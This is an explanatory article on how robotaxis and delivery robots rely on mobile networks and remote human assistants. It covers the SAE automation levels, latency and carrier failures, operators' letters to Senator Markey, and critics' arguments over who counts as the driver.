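# How robotaxis and delivery robots depend on mobile networks and remote human help

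## What a driverless vehicle does on board and what it gets over the network

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no driver on board. A delivery robot is a smaller machine that brings meals or parcels along sidewalks or streets. Both steer and brake using onboard sensors and computers. They also maintain a data connection, usually over cellular networks, to servers and staff at the company that runs them. People disagree about how much the driving depends on that connection, and the disagreement has become public because fleets stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan.

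The automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software on the vehicle that does the driving. The link is the two-way data connection between the vehicle and its company. A fleet server is a company computer at the other end of the link. It assigns trips, sends out map and closure updates, and passes requests from vehicles to staff.

### One trip from request to drop-off

A rider enters a destination in an app. The phone sends the request to a fleet server, which picks a vehicle and sends it the pickup point and destination over the mobile network. The vehicle needs the network for this step because it has no other way to receive the request. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), standard J3016 from the engineering society SAE International, excludes choosing destinations and scheduling trips from the driving task. It puts trip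 authorization under "fleet operations", together with payment, repairs and dealings with the police.

A driverless vehicle carries a stored map far more detailed than the one on a phone, with lane edges, curbs, stop lines and the position of traffic signals. Software locates the vehicle by matching sensor readings against that map, with help from satellite positioning, wheel rotation and motion sensors. This basic method works without a cellular signal, because satellite positioning needs only a receiver. Closures and changed routes come over the network, since the stored map can't show new events such as a water main that burst that morning. A vehicle that misses a closure update will drive up to the barrier and have to deal with it there.

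The automated driving system repeats a loop many times a second. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop's usual four stages. Perception software detects objects in the data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Prediction software estimates where each object will go next. Planning software computes a path that avoids those objects and obeys traffic law, and control software turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. Newer designs merge some of these stages into a single trained model.

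The loop has to run on board because network delay is too long for real-time driving. In February and March 2026, seven companies that build or run driverless vehicles wrote to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked about their remote staff. Waymo's letter gives the median one-way latency, the time data takes to travel between vehicle and person, as about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 for those abroad. Sending a picture out and an instruction back therefore takes about 300 or 500 milliseconds. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels 3.4 meters in the shorter time and 5.6 in the longer, not counting the time the person needs to look at the picture and respond. That is too late if a cyclist swerves around an open car door. All seven companies told Markey that the automated driving system does the real-time driving in normal service.

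When cones and a double-parked truck leave no path that the planning software rates as clearly right, the vehicle may send a confirmation request, a question to remote staff about whether its reading of the scene or its plan is correct. Motional, a robotaxi developer with its assistance center in Las Vegas, described such a case at a pickup zone with unusual traffic controls. The vehicle stops and sends the context and a proposed plan. A person approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage. When it is time to move, the automated driving system checks its surroundings again and stays put if something has entered the path.

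The person who answers a car's request has usually not been watching that car. At Waymo, each request goes to any free agent certified for that kind of question, who then returns to a common pool. The average wait for an answer is a few seconds, including network transmission time. Waymo also wrote that its system sends requests even when it could confidently proceed, and resolves the vast majority itself before an agent replies. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how often its cars need help. Interiano (2026), writing for the trucking company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared its staff's role to that of a dispatcher who gives a human driver information.

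Riders use the link too. In Tesla's Austin service, a passenger who requests help gets a two-way audio connection to a remote operator. After a drop-off, Waymo's staff may check whether the cabin is empty and clean. If the vehicle detects a collision, an alert should reach operators in about 100 milliseconds, and a specialized team then talks to the rider and the police and arranges a tow. The vehicle begins to pull over with or without that team's confirmation. It continuously reports its condition, so the company knows about a failing sensor or a low battery. The company also sends software and map updates, but these can wait until the vehicle is back at a depot.

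Whether a job is done on board or over the network depends on how long it can wait. Braking can wait only a fraction of a second, so it stays on board. A blocked lane can wait some seconds, though this annoys the drivers behind, and a software release can wait days. The awkward cases are in the middle, where a vehicle that doesn't know what to do is in no danger of hitting anything but is blocking the way.

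### Assistance, remote driving and Levels 3 and 4

Companies use different names for their remote staff. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has "TeleGuidance tacticians", while Motional told Markey that it has "remote vehicle assistance" but no "remote assistance operators". SAE International's J3016 provides a common vocabulary. A new edition came out in September 2026, but the definitions below come from the 2021 edition, which much of the published argument uses.

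The driving task, or "dynamic driving task" in full, covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what appears there, planning maneuvers, and signaling to others, all in real time. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip, while the automated driving system still performs the whole driving task. In remote driving, a person elsewhere performs some or all of the task in real time and has the authority to overrule the automated driving system on how the vehicle moves.

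Remote assistance and remote driving differ in who executes the vehicle's motion and makes the final decision about it, not in how much the person contributes. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that cannot get past an unannounced construction zone. A person supplies a whole new path around it, but this still counts as assistance because the vehicle does the driving. In another example, a vehicle stops for a large object in its lane, and a person sees on camera that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. A critic could fairly reply that recognizing a bag is part of driving. Tesla allows its operators, as a last resort, to take direct control of a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour. Under these definitions that is remote driving, even if it is rare and slow.

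SAE's definition limits remote assistance to cases where the system meets "a situation it cannot manage". Waymo says its vehicles also request help in situations their system can manage, so its practice is slightly broader than the standard. The definition doesn't establish whether the vehicles depend on the answers to those requests or use them only as a second opinion.

When a trip goes wrong, the vehicle should end up in a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip "cannot or should not be continued". The vehicle may stop in its current lane, move out of traffic first, or even return to the depot, depending on what has failed and where. The movement that gets it there is called a minimal risk maneuver, but the 2021 standard has no entry for that term. Its nearest equivalent is "fallback", the response to a serious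 system failure or to leaving the operational design domain. That domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the company designed the system.

In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) borrow their definitions of a minimal risk maneuver, one of which describes it as a maneuver that aims to minimize risk in traffic by stopping in a safe condition. They add their own condition that the vehicle must analyze its surroundings, so one that just stops has not performed a minimal risk maneuver, even if no harm results. They also avoid calling the result "safe" because the least risky option available may still carry more risk than people accept. Tandon and colleagues collect cases in which a stopped vehicle avoided a crash but blocked an ambulance or a fire engine.

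Level 3 and Level 4 automation differ in who must act when the system reaches its limit. At Level 3, the automated driving system does all the driving within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over. The system alerts that person to drive or stop the vehicle, and keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without relying on a person to take over.

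At Level 3, SAE allows the person who takes over the driving to be either in the car or at a remote site, connected by wireless. If the wireless link fails, the car loses contact with the remote person who is supposed to handle an emergency. A Level 4 vehicle has to cope without that person, which is why the Level 4 label matters so much to operators of driverless services.

A Level 4 vehicle may still need human help to finish a trip. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) summarizes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk", though SAE warns that its one-line summaries are not the definitions. A vehicle that mitigates risk by pulling over at every blocked lane and waiting for advice can therefore qualify as Level 4. The level also describes the role that the manufacturer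 designed the system to play, which no road test can establish, so it doesn't show how often a given fleet needs help.

### The path of a message

When the vehicle sends its confirmation request at the double-parked truck, a modem on board turns the data into a radio signal and transmits it to a nearby cell tower. The tower sends the data, usually by fiber, to the carrier's core network, the central computers that check whether the modem has a valid subscription and route its traffic. The core network forwards the data to the company's servers over the public internet or a private connection. A fleet server assigns the request to a person, and the scene appears on that person's screen. The person's answer returns to the vehicle by the same route.

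The vehicle may send live video from several cameras, while the remote helper's answer can be as small as a "yes" or a few points on a map. A weak connection therefore tends to degrade the video before it blocks the reply.

Distance adds relatively little delay, since light in glass fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A distance of 1,000 miles adds roughly 8 milliseconds each way, which is consistent with Waymo's statement that its two US centers are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency to the vehicles. Waymo's other two centers are in the Philippines, some 11,000 kilometers from California. That distance adds at least 55 milliseconds, about half of the extra 100 milliseconds that Waymo reports. The rest presumably comes from indirect cable routes and equipment along the way. May Mobility, which runs its assistance from Michigan, reported 100 to 140 milliseconds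 from vehicle to center, and Nuro reported a total delay of "a few hundred milliseconds". These differences matter a great deal for remote driving but hardly at all for advice, because the person giving it needs seconds to understand the scene.

### How the link fails

Many failures look the same from the vehicle's side because all it detects is that no response arrives. Their causes differ in how many vehicles they affect, how long they last and whether anyone can predict them.

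Coverage gaps are the mildest kind of network problem. A tunnel, parking garage or steep hill blocks the signal, which returns once the vehicle has passed. Most gaps stay in the same place, so a company can map them and route its vehicles around the worst ones.

Congestion is less predictable. All the devices on a tower share its radio capacity, so each gets less when a crowd leaves a stadium. Short messages may still get through while video freezes, so a vehicle can appear connected on the company's systems while the person trying to help it is looking at an old picture. Zoox said in its letter that even if the tactician's view is stale, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with its actual surroundings.

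Towers also need electricity. When the grid fails, they switch to batteries, which at many sites last for hours rather than days. Some sites also have a generator, which runs for as long as somebody brings fuel. A blackout therefore affects the link late and unevenly. Towers drop out one by one as their batteries run down, and those still working take on their traffic, plus that of households that have lost their home internet. Traffic signals, however, can go dark at once. This can drive up confirmation requests across a whole city, as it did in San Francisco in 2025, and in a long blackout the increase can come well before the first tower shuts down.

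In a carrier fault, a bad software change or a cut fiber in the core network keeps data from flowing, even though the towers have power and a phone may show full signal bars. Such a fault can cover a region or a country, and it affects every vehicle there that relies on that carrier.

Finally, the failure can be at the company's own end. If a fleet server fails, the vehicles get no trips, updates or answers, even if the cellular network is working. The company's vehicles can lose service in several cities at once, while other companies' vehicles on the same streets are unaffected. The building where the staff work can also go out of service. Zoox keeps several centers so that work can continue even during a fire drill, and Waymo reassigns work among its four sites. A fleet stall occurs when many of one company's vehicles stop in the same period from a shared cause, as in Wuhan in 2026.

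### What a second carrier can and cannot fix

The usual remedy for a weak connection is a multi-carrier modem, which has subscriptions to two or more mobile networks. The modem may switch networks when one gets weak, which can briefly interrupt the connection. Or it may send the same data over two networks at once, so that the receiver can use whichever copy arrives first. This costs more, but the connection isn't interrupted as long as one of the networks works.

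How much a second carrier helps depends on whether the two networks fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each carrier is unavailable to a vehicle 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both are out together 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each carrier's downtime instead comes from causes that hit both, the joint downtime rises to about nine and a half hours a year. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes, so a third carrier exposed to the same causes would barely reduce it.

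Several carriers can fail at once because they often rent space on the same masts and capacity in the same fiber. A tunnel can also block all their signals, a crowd can load all their networks, and a blackout can drain all their backup batteries. A second carrier therefore helps most when one network has a coverage gap, local congestion or a fault in its core. It helps little in a long blackout, and not at all when the fleet server fails, since every carrier delivers its data to that server.

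The companies have published little on this point. Nuro wrote of "multiple backups" that keep the connection stable, and Motional mentioned redundancy at multiple layers. None of the seven letters gives the number of carriers or how often vehicles lose the connection. Brettin and colleagues, of the Technical University of Braunschweig and the remote-driving company Vay, think a reliable enough connection is almost impossible to guarantee. They propose to base where a vehicle with remote support may drive on whether it can carry out a minimal risk maneuver there, instead of on network quality. That seems the right place to start, because a company can test its own vehicle's fallback but can't prevent a carrier's mistakes.

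### Where people disagree

Much of the disagreement over robotaxis and their remote staff is about three questions, and people often treat an answer to one as if it settled the others.

Companies largely agree that the vehicle steers and brakes in traffic on its own. It is harder to say whether it also makes judgments alone. If a person tells the vehicle that the object ahead is an empty bag and the vehicle then drives over it, one can accurately say either that the vehicle drove and the person advised or that the two shared the driving.

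Markey asked each company how often its vehicles receive remote help, and none gave a rate. Aurora replied that it varies, while Waymo and May Mobility treated the figures as confidential. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a system needs advice once a month or on every trip, which would greatly affect how it behaves in a blackout.

A vehicle may stop because it has reached the limit of its ability or because its company has chosen to have it stop. Motional wrote that it brings vehicles to a safe state after a loss of connection "out of an abundance of caution" and to keep track of its fleet, which describes a policy. Zoox wrote that its system can operate fully without a connection to its remote staff. SAE's phrase "cannot or should not be continued" covers both kinds of stop, and they look identical from the sidewalk. Telling them apart would require knowing what the automated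 driving system could have done if the company had let it continue.

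## The operators' view: the vehicle drives and people only advise

Six of the seven companies that answered Markey wrote that nobody outside the vehicle drives it in service. Tesla, the exception, allows low-speed remote control as a last resort.

The companies say that their planning software treats an answer from staff as one more input, alongside the map and the sensor data, and checks for obstacles again before the car moves. If so, late or missing advice delays the car but doesn't cause a crash, and a lost connection affects service and traffic more than safety. Interiano described this as a requirement at Aurora, where a truck should be no less safe if a specialist fails to answer it "for whatever reason".

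Waymo also points to its crash record in its letter to Markey, reporting that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. But staff were on call during those miles, so the record can't show how the cars would have done without them.

### From an ambiguous scene to an answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the fullest public description of a request for help, which it compares to a quiz contestant phoning a friend. At the time, Waymo's cars drove tens of thousands of miles a day in four cities. By February 2026 they were driving more than half a million miles a day, but the letter to Markey describes the same sequence.

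Suppose a car approaches a construction site where cones in an unusual pattern might close the lane or only shift it to one side. The automated driving system sends staff a question about which lane the cones close. Waymo describes another ordinary case in its California filing on the 2025 blackout, in which a car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but may request confirmation from staff.

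The automated driving system keeps driving while it waits for an answer, and it can carry on, slow down or stop. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers about 11 meters a second, so a question sent 100 meters before the cones leaves almost nine seconds for a reply. The car's view usually improves as it gets closer, and a van that hid half the cones may pull away. With the extra time and a better view, a car can resolve most of its questions before anyone replies, as Waymo says its cars do.

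However, the share of questions that the cars resolve first depends on how fast the staff answer as well as on how capable the cars are, so slower staff would make the cars look more independent. The share also does not measure how long a car stood in the road before it resolved the question.

Meanwhile, software looks for a free agent with the right certification. The certification also determines which tools the agent's account can open. For a driving question, the agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video, which may show, for example, whether a stopped truck has just pulled up or has been unloading for some time.

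The mildest advice an agent can give is a fact, such as that the cones close the right lane. The planning software then works out its own route. An agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. Waymo gives the example of a truck that needed to get through a blocked, narrow street. Waymo's cars don't normally drive across private driveways, but the agent's guidance let the car use one to clear the way.

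The automated driving system compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment. Waymo's letter describes a video in which a car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space. The agent then proposes that it merge back onto the road, and it does. Waymo wrote that before every software release, it checks that the system refuses unsafe paths.

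If the car rejects the advice, it may stop and later continue on its own. If it stays stuck, Waymo sends a roadside team to drive it away.

The check works best when advice conflicts with something the sensors can detect, such as a cyclist, and less well when the advice is wrong about the thing the car was unsure of. If an agent misreads the cones and says the wrong lane is closed, the lane that is actually closed may look empty to the sensors for some distance. Waymo appears to take such errors seriously. Under its staff rules, it measures agents on correctness as well as speed, withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, and requires more training before the agent can return to live work.

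Waymo has also built one tool that goes beyond advice. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

Staffing figures are some of the operators' best evidence, because a company that secretly drove its cars by remote control would need many drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public statement issued on the same day as the letter, reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Waymo keeps its own ratio confidential, so this one divides the whole fleet, including cars that were parked or charging, by all the agents on duty.

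A stricter count would include only the cars on the road. The fleet was driving more than four million miles a week. Assuming its cars average 20 miles per hour, including stops, they drive for 200,000 hours a week. That puts about 1,190 cars on the road at an average moment, or 17 per agent. One person can't steer 17 cars, so even by this count the service can't rely on continuous remote driving.

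These figures are much weaker evidence of how often the vehicles need advice. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly rides, that is at most 1 minute and 46 seconds of human attention per ride, enough for ten exchanges if each takes ten seconds of an agent's time. The true number is surely lower, since agents have idle time and other jobs, but the staffing is consistent with a service that needs advice on most rides or one that rarely needs it. The companies don't publish the request rate, which would settle the question.

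Waymo's remote workforce is also larger than the 70 agents on duty at any one time. Covering 70 posts at all hours takes about 294 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and training. Some of the agents on duty belong to the Event Response Team, the senior group that handles collisions and works entirely in the United States.

Roughly half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, through contractors that Waymo supervises. Senator Markey's office found that none of the other companies it surveyed used remote assistants overseas, and called the practice risky, partly because of the distance. Waymo had already argued in its letter that the route data takes through the network matters much more than geographic distance. The overseas centers add a median of a fifth of a second to a round trip, which is about 4 percent of the wait if an answer takes five seconds.

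That seems a good reply for advice to a car that is slowing down or standing still. But Markey had asked for the average and the worst case, and Waymo gave the median, which doesn't show how slow the slowest transmissions are. Waymo did say that when transmissions are too slow, agents escalate the problem, and the car looks for a safe place to pull over if it can't keep a stable connection.

Philippine agents must hold a local driver's license, have a clean driving record, pass a drug test and speak English at an upper-intermediate level. They also study the traffic rules of the places where the cars drive. For the harder requests, it is fair to ask how well they know American streets, and the latency figures don't measure this.

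The fleet has grown since February. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported about 4,000 vehicles in October and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, wrote that the service provides about half a million paid rides a week and that Waymo reportedly aims to have 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026. At the end of November the fleet was still far from that target. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported a recall of all 4,488 vehicles.

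None of these reports included a new count of agents, so the ratio of 43 to 1 holds only for February. If 70 agents were still on duty, the ratio would now be 64 to 1. To keep the February ratio, Waymo would need about 105 agents on duty for the November fleet and about 470 for 20,000 vehicles. The company expects to need fewer because it says improved software has "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it gave no figures for the decline. Growth on this scale will be some test of the claim that people only advise, because if the cars mostly need just advice, Waymo should be able to add cars much faster than agents.

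### How the other companies describe the job

May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis in partnership with cities and ride-hailing companies, describes a narrower job for its agents than Waymo does. Its vehicles propose driving choices that may go beyond their pre-approved behavior, and the agents approve these or suggest something else. The automated driving system can then reject, adjust or delay the suggestion. The agents have no access to steering or brakes. The company has only a few agents, and most work from 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m.

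Aurora's trucks run day and night, so its specialists work 12-hour shifts in Texas and Pennsylvania. They help with problems such as unusual road closures. Trucks on a freeway encounter fewer double-parked vans than taxis in a city, but stopping in the wrong place is more dangerous at freeway speed, so it matters more where a truck goes when it has no answer. Interiano says it pulls safely off the freeway.

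Aurora compares its staff to dispatchers. Waymo agrees with Aurora about what the job is but says the comparison is wrong. It has aircraft dispatchers in mind, who follow a flight from start to finish, while its own agents don't watch any particular car.

Nuro, which develops a driving system for other companies' vehicles, wrote that its assistants give "limited, structured input" and that the system overrides any input that could create a risk. It withheld most of the operational details Markey had asked for, citing security, privacy and confidentiality. Its letter therefore supports the operators' view mainly by describing how the system is designed to work.

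Zoox's tacticians monitor the fleet but take no part in the driving until a vehicle sends a request. They can then see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up. They can also see what the vehicle plans to do next, which lets them correct that plan instead of having to invent one. Zoox tracks how busy its tacticians are, and if they are overloaded, it calls in more, moves requests to another center or reduces the number of robotaxis available to riders.

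Taking vehicles out of service when helpers are busy is a sensible precaution, but it also suggests that the help affects how well the service runs, which limits the operators' case. Zoox's narrower claim, that its vehicles can drive safely without tacticians, still stands. This can be true even if the company needs tacticians to keep service moving across a whole city.

Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Only Motional said plainly that it had had none. Waymo treated the information as confidential, and May Mobility and Zoox referred Markey to their crash reports to the federal road safety agency. A list of incidents would help show whether remote advice can cause harm.

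### Motional's falling share of obstacle requests

Motional's letter to Markey was the only one of the seven to give a measured trend. In 2022, about 90 percent of the company's remote interactions were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026, the share was about 6 percent. Motional credits better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles. Some of the improvement may also come from the remote assistance, since Motional trains its driving software on paths its staff have reviewed.

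The large drop is in static obstacles' share of all requests, which also depends on the number of requests in other categories. The table starts from an invented 1,000 requests in 2022, 900 of them about static obstacles, and shows three later situations in which obstacles make up 6 percent.

| Situation in 2026 | Obstacle requests | Other requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other requests stay the same | 6 | 100 | 106 |
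| All requests stay the same | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Obstacle requests stay the same | 900 | 14,100 | 15,000 |

In the first situation, the vehicles need almost 90 percent less help than before. In the second, they need as much help as before, but for different reasons. In the third, they handle obstacles no better, and requests for other kinds of help have multiplied. Motional improved the relevant software, so the third seems unlikely unless its vehicles drove many times farther or began working in much harder places. But the percentages alone can't rule it out.

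The distance driven matters as well. Fifteen thousand requests would be an improvement on 1,000 if the vehicles had covered a hundred times as many miles. An outsider needs the number of requests per thousand miles, by category and by year. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen but doesn't give the numbers, and Motional's number measures something else. Together, the two claims make it plausible that the need for help is shrinking, as one would expect of software under steady development, but they don't show how much help the vehicles still need.

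### The industry's best practice and the audit of Waymo

A voluntary industry standard also supports the operators' view. AVSC (2023), published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), keeps SAE's distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. The consortium is an industry program run by an affiliate of SAE International, and Aurora says it led the work on the document. AVSC had announced Zoox as a new member three weeks before publication. According to SAE Update (2024), an SAE magazine, the consortium publishes a best practice only when every member agrees to it. The document is therefore a good guide to what the industry accepts, but the members are companies with an interest in where the line between advice and driving is drawn.

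The document divides an assistance session into three parts: collecting data from the vehicle, recognizing a trigger (a condition that calls for help) and responding. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* retells the document's example of construction equipment blocking a lane. Workers have sprayed temporary lines that lead onto the shoulder. The automated driving system determines that it should follow the lines, but it requests confirmation first because the rules usually forbid driving there. The remote assistant looks at the camera images and agrees, and the vehicle drives around the site.

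Philip Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* lists the other remote jobs that the best practice keeps separate from assistance. These include remote driving, monitoring, dispatching, customer support, and dealing with police and firefighters. The distinctions help when reading staffing figures, because Waymo's 70 agents do several of these jobs.

Under the best practice, remote assistance is not safety-critical, so the remote assistant has no duty to notice a danger and step in. Koopman, who teaches engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that frequent calls for help may therefore hurt a company's economics without being a safety problem. He saw the danger in a vehicle that should call for help but doesn't, because it is "driving confused without realizing it", and this is probably the most important limit on the operators' case.

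A remote agent who only answers a car's requests can't correct a mistake if the car doesn't ask for help, and nothing triggers a request when the car misreads a scene with high confidence. The faults behind Waymo's November 2026 recall could go uncorrected in this way. Rivers reported that Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

The industry's definitions are spreading beyond the United States. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, and a proposed change to its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* cites the 2023 best practice. The proposal covers cases in which a vehicle needs support with tactical decisions while its own system still performs the entire driving task, and it calls this a developing area. In August 2026, AVSC (2026) published a second best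 practice on how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants, and on the human factors that affect their work.

Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had reviewed its remote assistance program against the 2023 document over several months. The auditors examined training and working practices and spent several days watching operations at a site. According to Waymo's letter, they also considered cybersecurity and whether the agents' activities counted as remote assistance or remote driving. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the best practice.

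The audit supports one part of the operators' view, because outsiders watched the agents at work and agreed that their job was to advise. But this kind of audit checks whether a company follows recommended procedures, and Waymo's account mentions no measurement of how often its cars request help, how long they wait at busy times or how many requests the staff can handle at once. Waymo announced the result in November 2025, a month before the San Francisco blackout tested that capacity.

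## The critics' view: remote people and the network are part of the driver

Most informed critics object to treating remote staff's advice as separate from driving, though they accept that nobody in an office is secretly steering Waymo's cars. A driver has to make judgments as well as turn the wheel, and remote staff make some of those judgments. These critics therefore count the staff as part of the driver. They also include the network link, because the staff's judgments can't reach the car without it.

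### Judgments that can hurt people

According to Koopman, remote staff may have to judge whether a shape in the road is a person or a trick of the light, whether the car may cross into the oncoming lane to get around an obstruction, or whether it is safe to move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian. A wrong answer to any of these questions could kill someone, so he thinks it matters little whether the person answering has a steering wheel.

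In January 2024, a remote agent told a Waymo car in San Francisco that a red light was green. The car entered the intersection, and a moped rider crossing on green fell and slid, though nobody reported an injury. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that people would normally regard whoever decided to enter on red as the driver and blame that person for the result.

At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the vehicle is always in charge of the driving task and that the staff's information is one additional input. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replied that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to a computer, yet the person pressing it is driving. But a driver adjusts the pedal continuously and in real time, while a remote agent answers one question and moves on to another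 car, and that difference matters in SAE International's definitions. Koopman's comparison fits the red-light case better than it fits most requests, because in that case a single answer sent the car into cross traffic.

Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it requests help. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road the whole time. SAE does allow a vehicle to change levels mid-trip, but Level 2 seems a poor description here. Waymo's cars keep detecting and avoiding other road users while they wait, and the agents have no duty to look for dangers beyond the question they are answering. If the label were accurate, the situation would be worse than Koopman implies, because nobody would be doing the human driver's job of watching the road.

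In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, Bryant Walker Smith (2026), a law professor at the University of South Carolina who works on automated driving, treats the company as the driver, which acts partly through machines and partly through people. The company's responsibility is then the same whether the software or the agent misread the light. Koopman would also hold the manufacturer responsible for an agent's bad advice, but his reason is that its computer accepted the advice.

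Some state laws name the automated driving system as the driver. In an interview with Yoshida in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, Susanna Gallun, an attorney and transportation researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, said these laws leave remote assistance in a legal gray zone.

### Smith's case for Level 3

Smith has also questioned whether Waymo's cars deserve the Level 4 label. He returned to the question in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, after the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco, when cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. He repeated what he had written earlier that year, that he did not know what Waymo's system does while it waits for an answer. He considers it Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but thinks Level 3 is arguably more accurate if it simply pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not.

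Critics start from the requirement that a Level 4 system reach a minimal risk condition without human help. A car that stops halfway into an intersection is still a hazard until someone responds. They argue that the remote person is then finishing a job the system should have finished alone, which is the kind of duty a person has at Level 3.

The argument's weak point is its claim that such a pause falls short of a minimal risk condition. The 2021 standard lets a vehicle reach that condition by stopping in its own lane, and almost any stop reduces the risk of a crash compared with driving on while unsure of the scene. A car stopped in an intersection and a car parked at the curb could therefore both qualify. Smith knows this, and by December 2025 he had spent four years pushing SAE to add a "floor", a minimum standard that a stop would have to meet.

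His argument also fits poorly with the definition of Level 3, which requires a person ready to take over the driving. SAE (2021) illustrated the boundary with a driverless vehicle that needs help with a passing maneuver. The vehicle is Level 3 if a remote person drives it through the maneuver, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions that the vehicle carries out. Waymo's agents send instructions, so by SAE's example its cars are Level 4 even if they handle the wait for those instructions badly.

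Other parts of the standard also support Smith's argument. The 2021 edition added the term "failure mitigation strategy". According to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), this could include stopping in place with hazard lights on when a person fails to respond. A car that stops in its lane, sends a request and stays there because nobody answers closely fits that description. According to SAE Update (2021), the same edition clarified that a Level 3 system may perform some fallback by itself, so the ability to stop unaided doesn't prove that a vehicle is Level 4.

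SAE's rule that automation levels follow from a system's design supports arguments on both sides. Waymo can say that it designed the car to do all the driving. But a company that designs its cars to wait in traffic until a remote agent clears them has also given that agent a role in ending the hazard.

*Driving Automation Definitions*, on Smith's website Law of the Newly Possible, offers a plainer test. It separates trips on which a person must drive, if prompted, to maintain safety from those on which a person must do so only to reach the destination. Applied loosely to advice, the test gives different results for the same car in different places. A car waiting at the curb needs the agent only to reach its destination, but if it is waiting in front of a fire station, other people's safety depends on the agent's answer.

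Waymo's cars are probably Level 4 under the wording of the 2021 standard. Smith's argument is a stronger criticism of the standard than of that classification, because it shows how little a vehicle must do while waiting for remote help to still count as Level 4.

### The delay figures in Senator Markey's report

Markey's investigation produced the only set of delay figures that covers several companies, which his office published on March 31, 2026, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Average one-way latencies ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. May Mobility had one of the fastest averages, but its worst case was 500 milliseconds. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds, and Zoox reported a worst case of 333. At Motional, data took 300 milliseconds to travel from the vehicle to the staff and 80 to travel back. Aurora and Tesla reported neither an average nor a worst case.

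The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) concluded that each company had set its own safety limit, since no federal rule exists. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate, and announced that the senator was working on a bill.

Markey's office argues that these delays are dangerous, citing a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues which suggests that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Someone who steers over the link needs a nearly current picture to keep the vehicle in its lane. All the companies except Tesla say that their staff never steer remotely, and Markey's office concedes that no research has found a dangerous latency for remote assistance. It still suggests that the worst delays at May Mobility and Zoox may be too long for useful guidance in a dangerous situation.

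That inference from remote driving to remote assistance is weak, because agents take seconds to understand a scene however fast the network is. The total delay between the camera image and the car's movement matters more than the network delay, because a traffic light can change while the agent is still looking at the image.

The companies also reply that their vehicles don't use advice from remote staff to avoid collisions. In a statement quoted in The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*, Waymo said that its system controls the driving task even while it receives guidance, which is often an answer to a multiple-choice question.

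A crash in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 fits that account. A Waymo car traveling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit a child near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, the remote agent acted only after the collision. The agent called 911 and later directed the car to move to the curb.

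Koopman agrees that a remote person can rarely prevent a crash. He estimates that someone who has just joined may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand a chaotic scene. The delay figures are therefore of little use in judging whether a car will brake in time. Remote advice is more dangerous when it makes a safely stopped car start moving.

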